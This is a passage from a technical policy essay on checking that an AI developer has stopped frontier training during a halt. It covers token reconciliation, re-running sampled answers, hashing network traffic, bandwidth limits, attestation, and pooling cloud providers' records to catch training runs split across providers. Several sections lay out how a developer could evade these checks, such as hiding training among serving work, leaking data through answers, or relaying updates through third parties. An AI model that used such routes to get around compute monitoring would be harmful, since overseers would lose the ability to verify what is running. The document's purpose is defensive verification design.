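| Racks needed to write the answers | 0.18 trillion tokens at 100,000 a second | 20.8 |
| Racks left over | 100 − 62.5 | 37.5 |

At 40 percent of peak speed, the remaining 37.5 racks could perform 10^25 operations in eleven days. If the answers were twice as long and the prompts correspondingly shorter, the number of operations would stay the same, but the developer would need 79 racks instead of 62.5. A verifier who counted only operations would miss this difference.

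Lucid Computing used the AI model Claude to produce the estimates behind these speeds, and nobody has checked them on a real rack. A verifier should measure the speed directly by sending a known set of requests to one of the developer's racks while it runs its normal serving software. The developer then also doesn't have to reveal how many active parameters its model has, which it may regard as a trade secret.

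An honest developer will also have spare racks, because it needs enough capacity for its busiest hour. The verifier should therefore make the comparison hour by hour and check that the spare racks draw little power when demand is low. The tokens on the bill can also overstate the work the machines did, because servers can store and reuse the results of processing text that many prompts begin with.

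Power readings may help account for the busy racks. Kimpson and colleagues suggest that the verifier re-run some of the declared work on its own chips of the same model and measure the energy used. They assume that the developer's machines would use the same amount to within a few percent, with the difference due to firmware and cooling, which vary between sites.

A developer could also invent requests to make its machines look busy. For paying customers, the verifier can compare the token counts with invoices and payments, but nobody pays for the developer's internal use. The verifier therefore couldn't use payments to account for most of Anthropic's fleet. The developer could also report RL attempts as internal serving, and the token counts would still match the machines.

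The essay sets a target of explaining more than 95 percent of the computing. It assumes that a developer may have about 5 percent of its compute in secret data centers anyway and would gain little from hiding another 5 percent on its serving machines. The model terms need a tighter limit, because five of the 100 racks in the example could perform slightly more than 10^25 operations in ninety days. Nobody has demonstrated a robust version of this check even at 95 percent, although the essay concludes that it would probably work.

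### Re-running a sample of answers

To find out whether the weights on the serving machines have changed, the verifier can repeat some of their work:

1. Before the halt, the developer registers hashes of the weights and software it will use.
2. During the halt, it logs every request and answer, along with the settings that affect the result.
3. The verifier chooses some requests at random after the servers have answered them.
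4. It runs the registered model on those requests and compares the answers with the log.

A developer could change a model's behavior without changing the main weight file, so registering a hash of the weights is not enough. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which proposes a way to check answers by cryptographic proof, notes that the registration must also cover the program that splits text into tokens, the rules for choosing the next token and the software version.

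#### Inexact answers

A model can give slightly different outputs when it answers the same request twice. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The order depends partly on the batch size, which is the number of requests the chip processes together. Occasionally the difference is large enough to change a word in the answer.

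A verifier that tolerates such differences also gives the developer room to cheat. According to *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, current prototypes accept deviations in about 1 percent of outputs, and a developer could hide its best RL attempts among them. The essay estimates that a limit of 0.01 percent would make this impractical with published RL methods.

Cankaya shows that the differences are mostly predictable. He ran several AI models on Nvidia chips using two common serving programs, without the special settings that force repeatable results. The results matched exactly, even on different physical chips, when he kept the chip model, weights, software, batch size and division of work among chips the same. The exceptions came from a few routines for compressed weights, in which parts of the chip add numbers to a total in whatever order they finish.

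The verifier may not need the same chips, because Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates their rounding on an ordinary processor. For one part of a 4-billion-parameter model, the program reproduced all 71 million intermediate numbers he compared. But it doesn't yet cover the mixture-of-experts designs that most frontier models use, or chips from other makers. Anthropic also serves Claude on Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, so a verifier would need similar tests on those chips before it could treat a mismatch as evidence of cheating.

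#### How many answers to check

The verifier needs to check only a small sample of answers. If a fraction *p* of the answers is false and the verifier checks *k* of them, its chance of finding at least one false answer is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. By checking 3,200 answers, it has a 96 percent chance of detecting a developer that falsifies one answer in a thousand. Re-running 3,200 requests of average length on a model with 100 billion active parameters takes about 3.8 × 10^18 operations, or 80 minutes on one H100 at 40 percent of peak speed.

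However, Cankaya's example takes the 3,200 answers from only 50 batches of 64. If the developer falsified whole batches, the verifier would have only 50 independent chances to find a falsified one, and its probability of success would fall to about 5 percent. The verifier should instead choose each answer from a different batch. It could fill the remaining places with dummy requests, because Cankaya found that the text of the other requests in a batch made no difference. This would take 64 times as much computation, but still only about 86 H100-hours.

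#### Cost and secrecy

The developer can log the batch size, which adds one number per step, or use software whose results do not depend on it. An early version of such software from Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, slowed serving by about 20 percent, according to Cankaya. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reports minimal slowdown from the software it built for its V4 model, and *EigenAI* (2026), a company's description of its own service, claims a negligible slowdown. DeepSeek's model is the best evidence that repeatable serving can work at production scale, but no outside verifier has used it to check that training has stopped. The software also removes a useful clue, because a change in batch size no longer affects the answers.

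A system that makes serving fully repeatable may not make RL training repeatable. Cankaya tested only serving and points out that some training routines add numbers in an unpredictable order. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab and another project have since achieved fully reproducible RL training. That could help a verifier check permitted training, but the verifier doesn't need it to check that serving machines run a fixed model.

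Re-running an answer requires the model's weights and the customer's text, and developers will object to giving a regulator either. The simplest solution is to put the verifier's machine inside the developer's secure area and let it send out only a pass or fail. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a more limited form of access. The provider stores hashes of the intermediate results between blocks of the model, and the customer recomputes a randomly chosen block inside a chip's protected memory.

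A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method that would let the developer prove it ran the registered model without revealing the weights. Cankaya notes that such proofs have become considerably faster for language models but work only if the calculation is repeatable, so they don't solve the problem of inexact answers. *Seal, Then Sample* covers models of up to 70 billion parameters but proves only a sample of the layers.

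#### Limits on what each answer can depend on

A verifier may be able to rule out large training runs without knowing what model the developer is serving. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes checking for a property it calls compartmentalization. The paper argues that serving naturally has this property and that frontier training cannot have it. It also argues that a data center could not pass the test during a frontier run, even with training methods designed to evade it.

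This is plausible because training depends on far more changing data than serving users does. With the weights and code fixed, an answer depends only on the request, and a million tokens of text is about 4 megabytes. A training run has to carry its progress from one step to the next. By Lucid Computing's lowest estimate, that takes 8 bytes per parameter, or 8 terabytes for a trillion-parameter model, which is 2 million times as much. If a verifier can establish that every output depends only on fixed code and a few megabytes of input, the cluster is unlikely to be running frontier training. A small fine-tuning job may still be possible, because it can change the model's behavior with much less data.

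### Recording network traffic

Re-running samples works only if the log is complete. A developer could log every customer request correctly and leave out the RL attempts. The verifier therefore needs its own record of everything that enters and leaves the cluster.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that would sit on every cable between the cluster and the outside world. It computes a hash of the data passing through and sends only the hash to the verifier, while the developer stores the data. Later, the verifier picks a period at random, and the developer has to produce data that matches the hash for that period. The verifier can then recompute the answers in that data.

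Both the developer and the verifier can watch the device work. An optical splitter, a passive component that divides a beam of light, gives the developer a copy of everything sent to the verifier, so the developer can confirm that the verifier receives only hashes. The device overwrites unused fields in the data packets and releases packets on a fixed schedule, because a developer could otherwise hide messages in those fields or in the packets' timing.

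Storing the traffic would be affordable. When a service sends an answer one token at a time, each token comes with about 200 bytes of packaging. The 100 racks in the worked case would therefore produce about 43 terabytes of traffic a day, or nearly 4 petabytes over ninety days.

Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if the verifier can't reproduce answers exactly, a fully loaded cluster of 200,000 chips could still hide about 40 megabits of data a second in its answers. At that rate, it could send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Exact re-running would prevent most of this leakage. A developer could also pass information through fake hardware failures, but only about a thousand bits a day at normal failure rates.

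They do not limit hidden incoming data, which matters more for RL because new weights have to reach the serving machines. An ordinary upload would be in the record, and the developer would have to explain it. A small update disguised as users' requests would be harder to find. The device also can't detect work whose results never leave the cluster, so the verifier still has to account for the machines' capacity.

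#### Whether the hardware is fast enough

Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* reports a test of the hashing step on artificial traffic. A single 32-core server kept up with a 400-gigabit link when packets were large, but not when they were 64 bytes, the smallest size. The company concluded that hashing at this speed was practical for ordinary packet sizes of 1,500 bytes and above. Each link would need its own server, and these servers would take up a lot of space inside a data center but much less at its outside connections.

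The choice of hash function needs more work. The two fastest functions in Amodo Design's tests use a secret key. A developer that knew the key might be able to construct false data with the right hash. If only the verifier knew it, the developer could not check that the device was sending nothing but hashes. BLAKE3, which needs no secret key, reached full speed only with packets of 9,000 bytes.

Recording traffic inside the cluster would add protection, but it is further from being ready to use. Cankaya explains in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that all traffic to the outside passes through every level of the network, but servers inside the cluster can exchange data at a low level without passing a recorder placed higher up. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports that, as of November 2026, no published design could hash a model's internal data as it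 crossed the network.

The system for recording outside traffic is still only a design. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. The system would also depend on someone making sure that no unrecorded cable or wireless link leaves the cluster. In a rented data center, the provider controls the building and can do much of that work, but the developer has to store the data and any keys needed to decrypt it.

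### Limiting bandwidth

A bandwidth limit makes it slow to move weight updates between groups of servers but leaves enough capacity for requests and answers. The verifier only needs to know how much data passes through, so the contents can stay encrypted.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, tested a limit on traffic between two servers with two Nvidia A100s each. Ordinary training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes a second between the servers, while answering text requests averaged about 10 kilobytes a second. Image generation peaked at about 700 kilobytes a second. A limit of 1 megabyte a second therefore allowed all the serving tasks but made ordinary training impractically slow.

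They also tried DiLoCo, a training method in which each server runs hundreds of steps on its own before the servers combine their results. It cut the total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but each exchange still caused an easily visible spike of 150 to 200 megabytes a second.

These results don't carry over to RL, which Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test. In RL, the serving machines only need to receive new weights from time to time. The table shows how long each transfer would take under three proposed limits. The one-terabyte file represents a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter. The 3-gigabyte file is the essay's example of a small, separate part of a model that one group of servers could run. The 100-megabyte file represents a low-rank (LoRA) update.

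| Limit | Source | 1 terabyte | 3 gigabytes | 100 megabytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 kilobytes a second | *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* | 116 days | 8 hours | 17 minutes |
| 1 megabyte a second | Sarbakysh and Moskvin | 12 days | 50 minutes | Under 2 minutes |
| 125 megabytes a second | Lucid Computing | 2.2 hours | 24 seconds | 1 second |

Lucid Computing chose its much higher limit to prevent a different kind of training, the pre-training of a model ten times the size of today's largest. It estimates that its design would multiply the cost of that training by at least 350. The design also sends each request to a random rack, which makes it hard to use racks together. But at 125 megabytes a second, a developer could replace a trillion-parameter model every 2.2 hours, which is often enough for RL by the essay's estimate. Even the tightest limit in the table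 would not stop small fine-tuning updates.

The essay suggests erasing the servers' memory every few minutes, so that a slow upload could never finish. The verifier would then reload the registered model over a separate fast connection. To be sure no secret model survived, the verifier would have to erase more than 99.99 percent of the memory, which is probably impractical, according to the essay.

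*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) concludes that bandwidth limits are likely to be ineffective because a determined and skilled developer could evade them too easily. Sarbakysh and Moskvin reply that the paper considers chips with ordinary internet connections, whereas their own proposed limits are much tighter. Their reply is fair for pre-training, but not for RL or low-rank updates, which they accept might also escape their limits.

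#### Who sets the limit

In the Sarbakysh and Moskvin test, the monitoring software ran on the servers, where a developer could easily falsify the readings. A provider that runs the network can set the limit on its own switches. At a campus where the developer runs the network, the verifier would need its own equipment or regular inspections.

Bandwidth limits can also slow down serving. Large models run on groups of dozens of chips that exchange data constantly, so the limit has to apply between groups, not within them. The developer also needs an exception for loading a model. Lucid Computing's design goes further and requires web searches and other tools to run outside the racks, which the company admits would disrupt some research software. For plain text serving, the changes should be modest. Anthropic already limits outgoing bandwidth as part of protecting its weights from theft, according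 to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, so at least one frontier developer uses the basic method.

A provider can learn something from traffic records even without a limit on traffic. An ordinary serving cluster loads weights when it starts new copies of a model or installs a new version. If large files reach many servers every few minutes, the provider should ask why. A developer could hide training by sending smaller updates, but an honest one should be able to explain each large transfer easily.

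### Hardware attestation

Some processors can produce a signed report of the software they loaded. The maker puts a secret key in the chip, and the chip uses it to sign a hash of the software. A verifier can check the signature and compare the hash with that of the registered version. These chips usually also encrypt the memory the software runs in, so the cloud provider can't read it. The industry calls this confidential computing.

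For a halt, the approved software would have to refuse any weights except the registered ones. Most serving programs will run whatever weights the operator gives them, so a report that only identifies a familiar serving program isn't enough. The verifier therefore has to review the code that loads the weights and collect reports from every serving machine, since reports from half the fleet wouldn't show what the other half is running.

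This technology is already on sale. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft Azure service that runs a language model in a protected virtual machine and publishes which versions of the model and software it approves. Anthropic has published its own technical approach. But a developer may not be able to move its whole fleet to such a service, and an equivalent may not exist for every type of chip that Anthropic uses.

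A certificate for each answer would be more useful, because it would link the answer to the request and the exact weights. *Beyond Training* (2026) found research designs for such certificates but no company that sold them. Anthropic and Google sign some of their models' intermediate reasoning, but these signatures serve a different purpose and don't cover the whole calculation.

Security researchers keep finding ways to break protected chips, often by tampering with the machine itself. Someone who extracts a chip's key can sign a false attestation report. This is a serious problem for agreements between hostile governments, each of which controls its own data centers. It is less serious when a developer rents from a cloud provider, because the developer normally can't touch the machines and would need the provider's help. At sites where the developer owns or leases the chips and its own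 staff maintain them, the problem is serious again, and the verifier should treat attestation only as support for other evidence.

### What could be in place within weeks

A provider can check the most by itself when it hosts the developer's models for its own customers, as Amazon does on Bedrock. It can count the tokens, confirm the weights and re-run requests if its contracts allow. For the rest of the developer's machines, the great majority, the division of work would look roughly like this. The times are estimates for a cooperative developer.

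| Check | What the provider can do alone | What it needs from the developer | Time to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token reconciliation | Supply machine counts, hours and power readings | Request logs, internal usage and a speed test | Weeks |
| Re-running samples | Very little | Registered weights and software, detailed logs, a place to re-run requests | Weeks for a trial, months for a fleet |
| Recording traffic | Count data on links it runs | Stored traffic and decryption keys | Months |
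| Bandwidth limits | Set limits on switches it runs | Changes to the serving software; access where the tenant runs the network | Weeks |
| Hardware attestation | Offer suitable protected machines | Software that accepts only registered weights | Weeks where already in use, otherwise months |

In the first week, the developer should register its weights, and the provider should start recording large transfers into the serving clusters. The developer can then move its customers onto as few racks as peak demand allows and switch the others off. In the worked case, this could switch off up to 37 of the 100 racks, which is more than better token measurement is likely to rule out. The provider can then disconnect or limit the fast network between the remaining groups of servers.

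Re-running should be tried first on the clusters that serve the developer's own staff. No customer pays for those tokens, so the verifier has no invoices to compare them with, and RL attempts would be easiest to hide there. If the developer can't yet reproduce its models' answers on some type of chip, it should move internal use to chips where it can, or accept a low cap on internal use until it fixes this.

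## Combining several providers' records to detect a divided training run

Suppose four providers each rent a developer 500 H100s whose use nobody can explain. The verifier wants to rule out any training run above 10^25 operations, the limit in the model terms. In ninety days, at 40 percent of peak 8-bit speed, 500 H100s could perform about 3 × 10^24 operations. Each provider can therefore accurately report that the developer could not have exceeded the limit on that provider's machines alone. But the four groups of machines together could have performed about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which is above the limit.

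A divided run is one training run that a developer spreads over several accounts or providers so that no single record shows its full size. Researchers call this compute structuring, after the practice of splitting bank transactions to stay under the reporting limit. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists how to identify decentralized training as an open research question. Workload classification also becomes less accurate when several providers share the training, according to Ansari.

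### Successive and simultaneous division

In successive division, the developer trains at one provider for a while, saves a checkpoint, and continues from it at another. Each provider sees only a fraction of the operations, but each part has to run about as fast as an undivided run would, or the model will take too long to finish. Successive division therefore hides the size of a run much better than its speed.

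In simultaneous division, clusters at several providers work on the same model at the same time. Usually each cluster trains its own copy on different data, and the clusters regularly combine their changes. They can also split the model, with each cluster holding some of the layers and passing intermediate results to the next. Either way, the run looks small and slow at every provider, but the clusters have to exchange data.

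RL is especially easy to divide, because the machines that generate attempts and the machines that train on them can be at different providers. The largest decentralized RL run up to December 2025 was INTELLECT-2, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). More than 800 machines contributed to it, and generating attempts took four times as much computing as training on them. At most of the providers in such a run, the verifier would again have to distinguish RL from serving.

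### The method of Seferis and Fist

The most detailed proposal for finding divided runs comes from Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, a paper for the AAAI conference on AI research. It rests on five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten cloud providers can host a frontier training run.
- Providers can record each job's machines, duration, network speed and data traffic without reading the customer's code or data. Seferis and Fist take this from Heim and colleagues.
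- Providers can establish who their customers are.
- Providers report large jobs, and the customers behind them, to one another or to a central body.
- A developer wants to finish training within about 18 months. Most runs take around 100 days. If the checks force a developer to spend three years or more, Seferis and Fist consider that safe enough, because the rest of the field will have moved ahead by then.

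The first of the method's two algorithms sorts each job into one of three classes. If the customer declares that the job is training, the provider classes it as training. Otherwise, the provider compares the job's total operations, its operations per second and the bandwidth between its servers with three thresholds. A job that reaches all three counts as training, a job that reaches one or two counts as potentially training, and a job that reaches none counts as something else. Seferis and Fist suggest a threshold of 10^24 total operations, a hundredth of the 10^26 in the 2023 US executive order, so that the provider also notices the parts of a divided run.

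The second algorithm collects one customer's suspicious jobs from all the providers. For every period between the start of the earliest job and the end of the latest, it makes three sums:

1. the operations of jobs that ran one after another;
2. the operations of jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data;
3. the operations of both kinds together.

If the sum for any combination of jobs reaches the legal limit on total operations, or a threshold for speed, somebody inspects the customer. As written, the algorithm checks every combination, and a hundred jobs have about 10^30 of them. A verifier can avoid most of this work by finding the combination with the largest total, because if that one is below the limit, so are the others.

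Seferis and Fist argue that a developer can't defeat this method by disguising its training, because disguise can only add activity. The developer can generate fake internet traffic or run pointless calculations alongside the training, but it can't remove the operations the training needs. This argument is convincing for operations but weaker for bandwidth, because newer training methods need much less of it.

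The paper argues from assumptions and reports no field test, and some of those assumptions are outdated. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed contracts with at least ten cloud providers between them. A provider can also host part of a frontier run without being able to host all of it, so more companies matter than the paper assumes. Where the developer runs the network or rents bare metal, the provider may lack some of the measurements.

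### Why ordinary serving sets off the alarm

Seferis and Fist want the speed threshold low enough that training a frontier model below it would take at least three to four years, but they do not give a number. A run of 10^26 operations spread over three years (about 94.7 million seconds) would average 1.06 × 10^18 operations a second. About 1,070 H100s could do that at their full 16-bit speed, or half as many at their full 8-bit speed.

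This threshold also happens to suit the model terms. To perform 10^25 operations in ninety days, a developer must average 1.29 × 10^18 operations per second. The threshold for total operations would have to be lower, though. A hundredth of the limit in the model terms is 10^23 operations. About 16 H100s running at 40 percent of peak 8-bit speed could reach that during the halt, so almost any real job would meet that threshold.

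Even with the right threshold, a single provider can miss a training run that is divided among several. A developer that used ten providers and stayed just below 1.06 × 10^18 operations per second at each could complete 10^26 operations in about 110 days without exceeding the threshold at any of them.

False alarms are a much more common problem. The 100 racks described earlier, which serve 300 million requests a day, perform about 1.7 × 10^19 operations a second. That is sixteen times the speed threshold, and they pass 10^26 operations in 69 days. OpenAI's serving capacity at the end of 2025 was nearly fifty times as large. If the method were applied to raw usage records, it would flag a frontier developer at almost every provider every day, whether or not the developer had stopped training.

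The alarm is informative only after the verifier subtracts permitted serving. The verifier starts with the developer's total capacity and subtracts everything it can show to be returned, switched off or serving. The rest is the unexplained remainder. The verifier should calculate this remainder for each cluster and each hour, add the results for all providers, and then apply the thresholds to the sum. It lists permitted training on the named cluster separately and counts it toward the limit.

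For a halt, this sum doesn't need to depend on whether the clusters exchanged data. Seferis and Fist need that condition because a customer may run many unrelated jobs, each of them lawful. The model terms limit all training during the halt, so unrelated jobs count too. Counting them also deals with the one failure that Seferis and Fist acknowledge, which is that some experiments train parts of a model almost independently and combine them only at the end, which might leave too little traffic to notice. The remainder would still include the operations used to train those parts, even if nobody noticed the traffic.

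The unexplained remainder will probably be too large to show whether the developer is still training. If the verifier can explain 95 percent of the computing on OpenAI's serving machines, the other 5 percent is about 43,000 H100-equivalents, some 27 times what would be needed to break the limit. Most of these chips may be idle except during the busiest hour of the day. The verifier should also add the providers' error margins in full, because many of the errors have a common source, such as the developer's token logs or a single test of serving speed, and can't be expected to cancel out.

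Rahman and Tajdari object that the whole method fails if customers can disguise training well enough to deceive each provider. They are right about serving clusters, because the subtraction is only as good as the provider's evidence that the machines were serving. The objection doesn't apply to a cluster that should be off, where any large amount of activity is suspicious. Traffic between clusters is a further test, since there is little reason for spare chips at different providers to exchange terabytes of data.

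### Training across distant sites

Seferis and Fist expected network traffic to reveal a training run divided among several providers at the same time, for three reasons. Even if a developer reduced communication a thousandfold, a frontier run would still exchange a great deal of data, and it would do so at regular intervals. Nobody had shown that methods for reducing communication worked at scale, since the experiments Seferis and Fist cite used models of at most about 1 billion parameters, on four servers with eight H100s each.

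Researchers have since trained much larger models this way. Most use a version of DiLoCo, the method with infrequent exchanges that Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried on two servers. Epoch AI reports that the sites training INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, trained for about 38 minutes and then took 7 minutes to exchange their changes. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes the largest of these models, with 72 billion parameters. The model's contributors could join or leave at any time and used ordinary internet connections. It was broadly competitive with conventionally trained models of similar size.

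The best evidence on how fast a divided run can train comes from *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026). A Google team trained a 12-billion-parameter model on eight groups of chips across four US regions. Training was about as fast as with all eight groups in one data center. The standard method was more than ten to twenty times slower across the same sites. The team calls that comparison somewhat contrived, because a company planning a large run would reserve more bandwidth.

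Pluralis Research, a company that develops decentralized training, divided the model itself into seven parts, and each contributor held only one. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that 330 contributors, mostly with consumer graphics cards, trained the 8.6-billion-parameter model in 40 days. The run continued through 669 arrivals and 607 departures.

| Run | Parameters | Reduction in communication | Result | Source |
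|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | One exchange per 100 steps, in 8-bit form | 7 minutes of exchange after every 38 of training | Epoch AI |
| Covenant-72B, March 2026 | 72 billion | Infrequent, heavily compressed exchanges | Broadly competitive with conventional models of similar scale | *Covenant-72B* |
| Google, April 2026 | 12 billion | About 236 times less bandwidth in a simulation with 5 billion parameters | About the speed of a single site | Douillard and colleagues |
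| Pluralis-8B, July 2026 | 8.6 billion | About 100 times less data between parts of the model | 63 percent of the efficiency of a conventional run on H100s | Avraham and colleagues |

The 236-fold reduction in required bandwidth, from 198 gigabits a second to 0.84, matches a simulation of the smaller model at eight data centers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) instead attributes the reduction to Google's 12-billion-parameter run.

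These runs are small by frontier standards. Assuming six operations per parameter for each token, Pluralis-8B needed about 2.6 × 10^22 operations, roughly 0.3 percent of the limit in the model terms. The largest decentralized runs that Epoch AI found in December 2025 had used about a thousandth as much computing as the largest conventional ones. The fastest active network, which belonged to the company behind Covenant-72B, performed 9 × 10^17 operations a second, just below the speed threshold calculated above.

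However, the main obstacle to larger runs is gathering enough computers from volunteers, and Epoch AI considers frontier-scale training over the internet technically feasible. A frontier developer already has the computers and can pay for good connections. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, although Epoch AI expects developers to enlarge individual sites first. Aigazine reports that Nvidia has demonstrated training of a 340-billion-parameter model across data centers 1,000 kilometers apart without a meaningful loss of performance. This secondhand account deserves less weight than Google's measurements.

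Dividing a training run also doesn't make the resulting model much worse. Epoch AI cites research in which going from one group of machines to eight had the same effect as reducing the training compute by a factor of 1.5. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) is more favorable, citing findings from the same line of research that the methods improve with model size and can outperform standard training in some settings. Models that Google trained this way matched its conventionally trained ones at up to 9 billion parameters. A developer determined to evade a halt would probably accept the loss in quality under either assessment.

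A developer may be able to divide a training run among providers even if they use different chips. Douillard and colleagues combined two generations of Google's TPUs in one run. In smaller experiments, Avraham and colleagues found that training tolerated tenfold differences in speed. Neither group combined GPUs, TPUs and Trainium chips, and doing so would require more engineering.

The argument that nobody has trained this way at scale is therefore much weaker now. A verifier can't rely on regular bursts of traffic either, because Google's version divides the model into 24 fragments and sends one at each step while training continues, which makes the traffic closer to a steady stream. But the sites still have to exchange a lot of data, and none of these runs came near the almost complete independence that Seferis and Fist say would defeat their method.

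A rule that covers only clusters with fast connections would miss a training run divided among slowly connected sites. Ansari notes that the reporting requirement in the 2023 US executive order applied to clusters with more than 100 gigabits a second of networking bandwidth. Google's simulated sites needed less than 4 gigabits a second between them, even without the strongest compression. The verifier should count the developer's clusters together, however slow the connections between them.

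### Traffic between providers

A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 2 terabytes (TB) at 16 bits (2 bytes) per parameter. The table compares the traffic from several ways of exchanging such a model with the traffic that a halted developer would still have. It assumes that each training step takes 23 seconds, as in INTELLECT-1, though steps in a frontier run could be faster or slower.

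| Traffic | Amount | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training, with an exchange at every step | About 7,600 TB a day in each direction | Constant |
| Full exchange every 45 minutes | 64 TB a day in each direction | Regular bursts |
| The same exchange in 4-bit form, with only a quarter of the changes sent | 4 TB a day in each direction | Smaller regular bursts |
| Google's schedule in 4-bit form | About 80 TB a day in each direction | Nearly constant |
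| Moving a run to another provider | About 6 TB per move | One direction, once |
| Serving 300 million requests a day | About 43 TB a day | Many users; rises and falls with demand |
| Delivering a finished model to a new site | 2 TB per delivery | One direction, once |

The amount of data transferred isn't enough on its own to identify training. A compressed exchange moves much less data in a day than ordinary serving does, and one full exchange is exactly as large as the lawful delivery of a model. Moving a training run takes more data than delivering a finished model because the developer also needs the training program's working numbers. Going by Douillard and colleagues, these bring the total to about three times the size of the weights. A developer could avoid transferring them by rebuilding them after the move, which would take some extra work.

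The destination of the traffic is more informative. Answers to customers go out in small pieces to very many places, whereas training updates pass back and forth repeatedly between the same few clusters. Some serving traffic may also pass between providers, because Anthropic uses its own software to distribute work among them. But the volume of forwarded requests and answers should match the token counts. If the token counts account for 1 TB of a day's traffic between two providers and the providers measured 5 TB, the developer has to explain the other 4 TB.

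Lawful model deliveries are easiest to recognize if the developer announces them. Before sending a model to a new site, the developer gives the verifier the file's size, hash, source and destination. The provider can confirm how much data was sent and when without decrypting it, and the verifier can compare the delivered file's hash with the registered one. In a training run the weights keep changing, so each exchange would involve an unregistered file. Announcements also help detect divided RL, in which new weights travel in only one direction and would otherwise look like a series of deliveries.

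Seferis and Fist propose a threshold for the data two jobs may exchange, equal to the model's size times the expected number of updates, reduced by a few orders of magnitude for safety. With an exchange every 45 minutes, a ninety-day run would make 2,880 exchanges and move about 5,800 TB in each direction. Dividing by a thousand gives a threshold of 5.8 TB, which three lawful deliveries would exceed. The verifier therefore has to subtract registered deliveries before applying the threshold, just as it has to subtract the operations used for serving from the operation count. Smaller models also need a lower threshold. A 72-billion-parameter model, compressed as in the third row of the table, would move only about 290 GB a day in each direction.

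Large transfers between one provider's sites are becoming normal. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* describes networks that Google, Cisco and Marvell are building to connect data centers on different campuses and even in different regions. Google intends to treat a whole campus as one system. Providers should report this internal traffic too, but the verifier will find it harder to tell training traffic from ordinary operations there. Traffic between competing providers has fewer innocent explanations, mainly backups, data sets, forwarded requests and model deliveries. The terms of the halt could ban other large transfers between them.

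A developer could send its updates through a third company, so that neither provider saw the other's address. One provider would record a large outgoing transfer to an unfamiliar company, and the other would record an incoming transfer of about the same size a little later. Either record on its own could look like a backup. Someone who held both could match the sizes and times, especially if the same pattern recurred for days. Delays and padding would make the match harder to find, but they would also slow the run or increase its traffic.

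Traffic records would not show a checkpoint carried between data centers on a physical drive. This method is practical when a training run moves from one provider to the next, but far too slow when the run needs regular exchanges between providers. To detect such a move, the verifier would have to rely on the capacity records, where unexplained activity would fall at one provider and then rise at another. Activity would also shift this way if the developer moved its customers between providers, but the token counts would shift too.

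### The shared record

Providers' records can be added together only if they describe the same things in the same way. Each provider can share a much shorter record than the detailed log it keeps, because the verifier can ask for more detail whenever a total looks wrong.

| Field | Common form | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | One code for the developer and everyone who rents on its behalf | Leaving an affiliate's machines out of the sum |
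| Cluster | A code for each cluster, with its site and the owner of the chips | Counting the same chips for two providers |
| Time | Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), with clocks accurate to one second | Treating successive jobs as simultaneous, or the reverse |
| Capacity | Number of chips of each type in each hour | Adding figures that providers converted differently |
| Explained use | Chip-hours returned, switched off, serving, or in permitted training, with the evidence for each | Mistaking a declaration for a measurement |
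| Traffic | Data sent and received each minute, by receiving or sending company | Missing an exchange that the developer spreads over many addresses |
| Model deliveries | Size, hash, source, destination and time | Mistaking a lawful delivery for training, or the reverse |
| Gaps and corrections | Start, end and reason | Treating missing data as zero |

#### One customer code

Seferis and Fist suggest identifying customers by codes instead of their legal names. The verifier has to issue the codes, because if each provider invented its own, the verifier could not tell when two codes referred to the same developer. Hashing the customer's name would not work well either. A missing comma in the name would produce a different hash, and anyone could check whether a hash belonged to a well-known developer by hashing that developer's name.

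The verifier assigns the developer a single code and gives every provider that code and a list of the affiliates, resellers and contractors that customer checks have linked to the developer. When the verifier finds another linked company, it asks the provider to relabel that company's records with the code, going back to the start of the halt.

#### Synchronized clocks

Hourly records are enough for capacity, but traffic needs finer records because a 7-minute exchange would be hard to recognize in a daily total. If providers report traffic by the minute, clock differences of up to a second will cause little error, and data centers normally keep their clocks closer than that. Mixing time zones is a more likely mistake. If one provider ends its billing day at midnight in California and another at midnight UTC, their daily totals cover periods that start seven or eight hours apart.

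Providers could report only the companies that exchange more than 100 gigabytes a day with the developer's machines, a cutoff based on the 290 gigabytes a day calculated above. They should add up the traffic for all of a company's addresses before applying the cutoff.

#### Common units for different chips

Amazon will report Trainium chips, Google will report TPUs, and most other providers will report Nvidia GPUs. The verifier can add them up in H100-equivalents, as Epoch AI does, if everyone uses the same conversion. If one provider reported 8-bit operations and another reported 16-bit operations, identical clusters of H100s would appear to differ by a factor of two. Providers should therefore report only the number and type of chips, and the verifier should convert them using one table that everybody can check.

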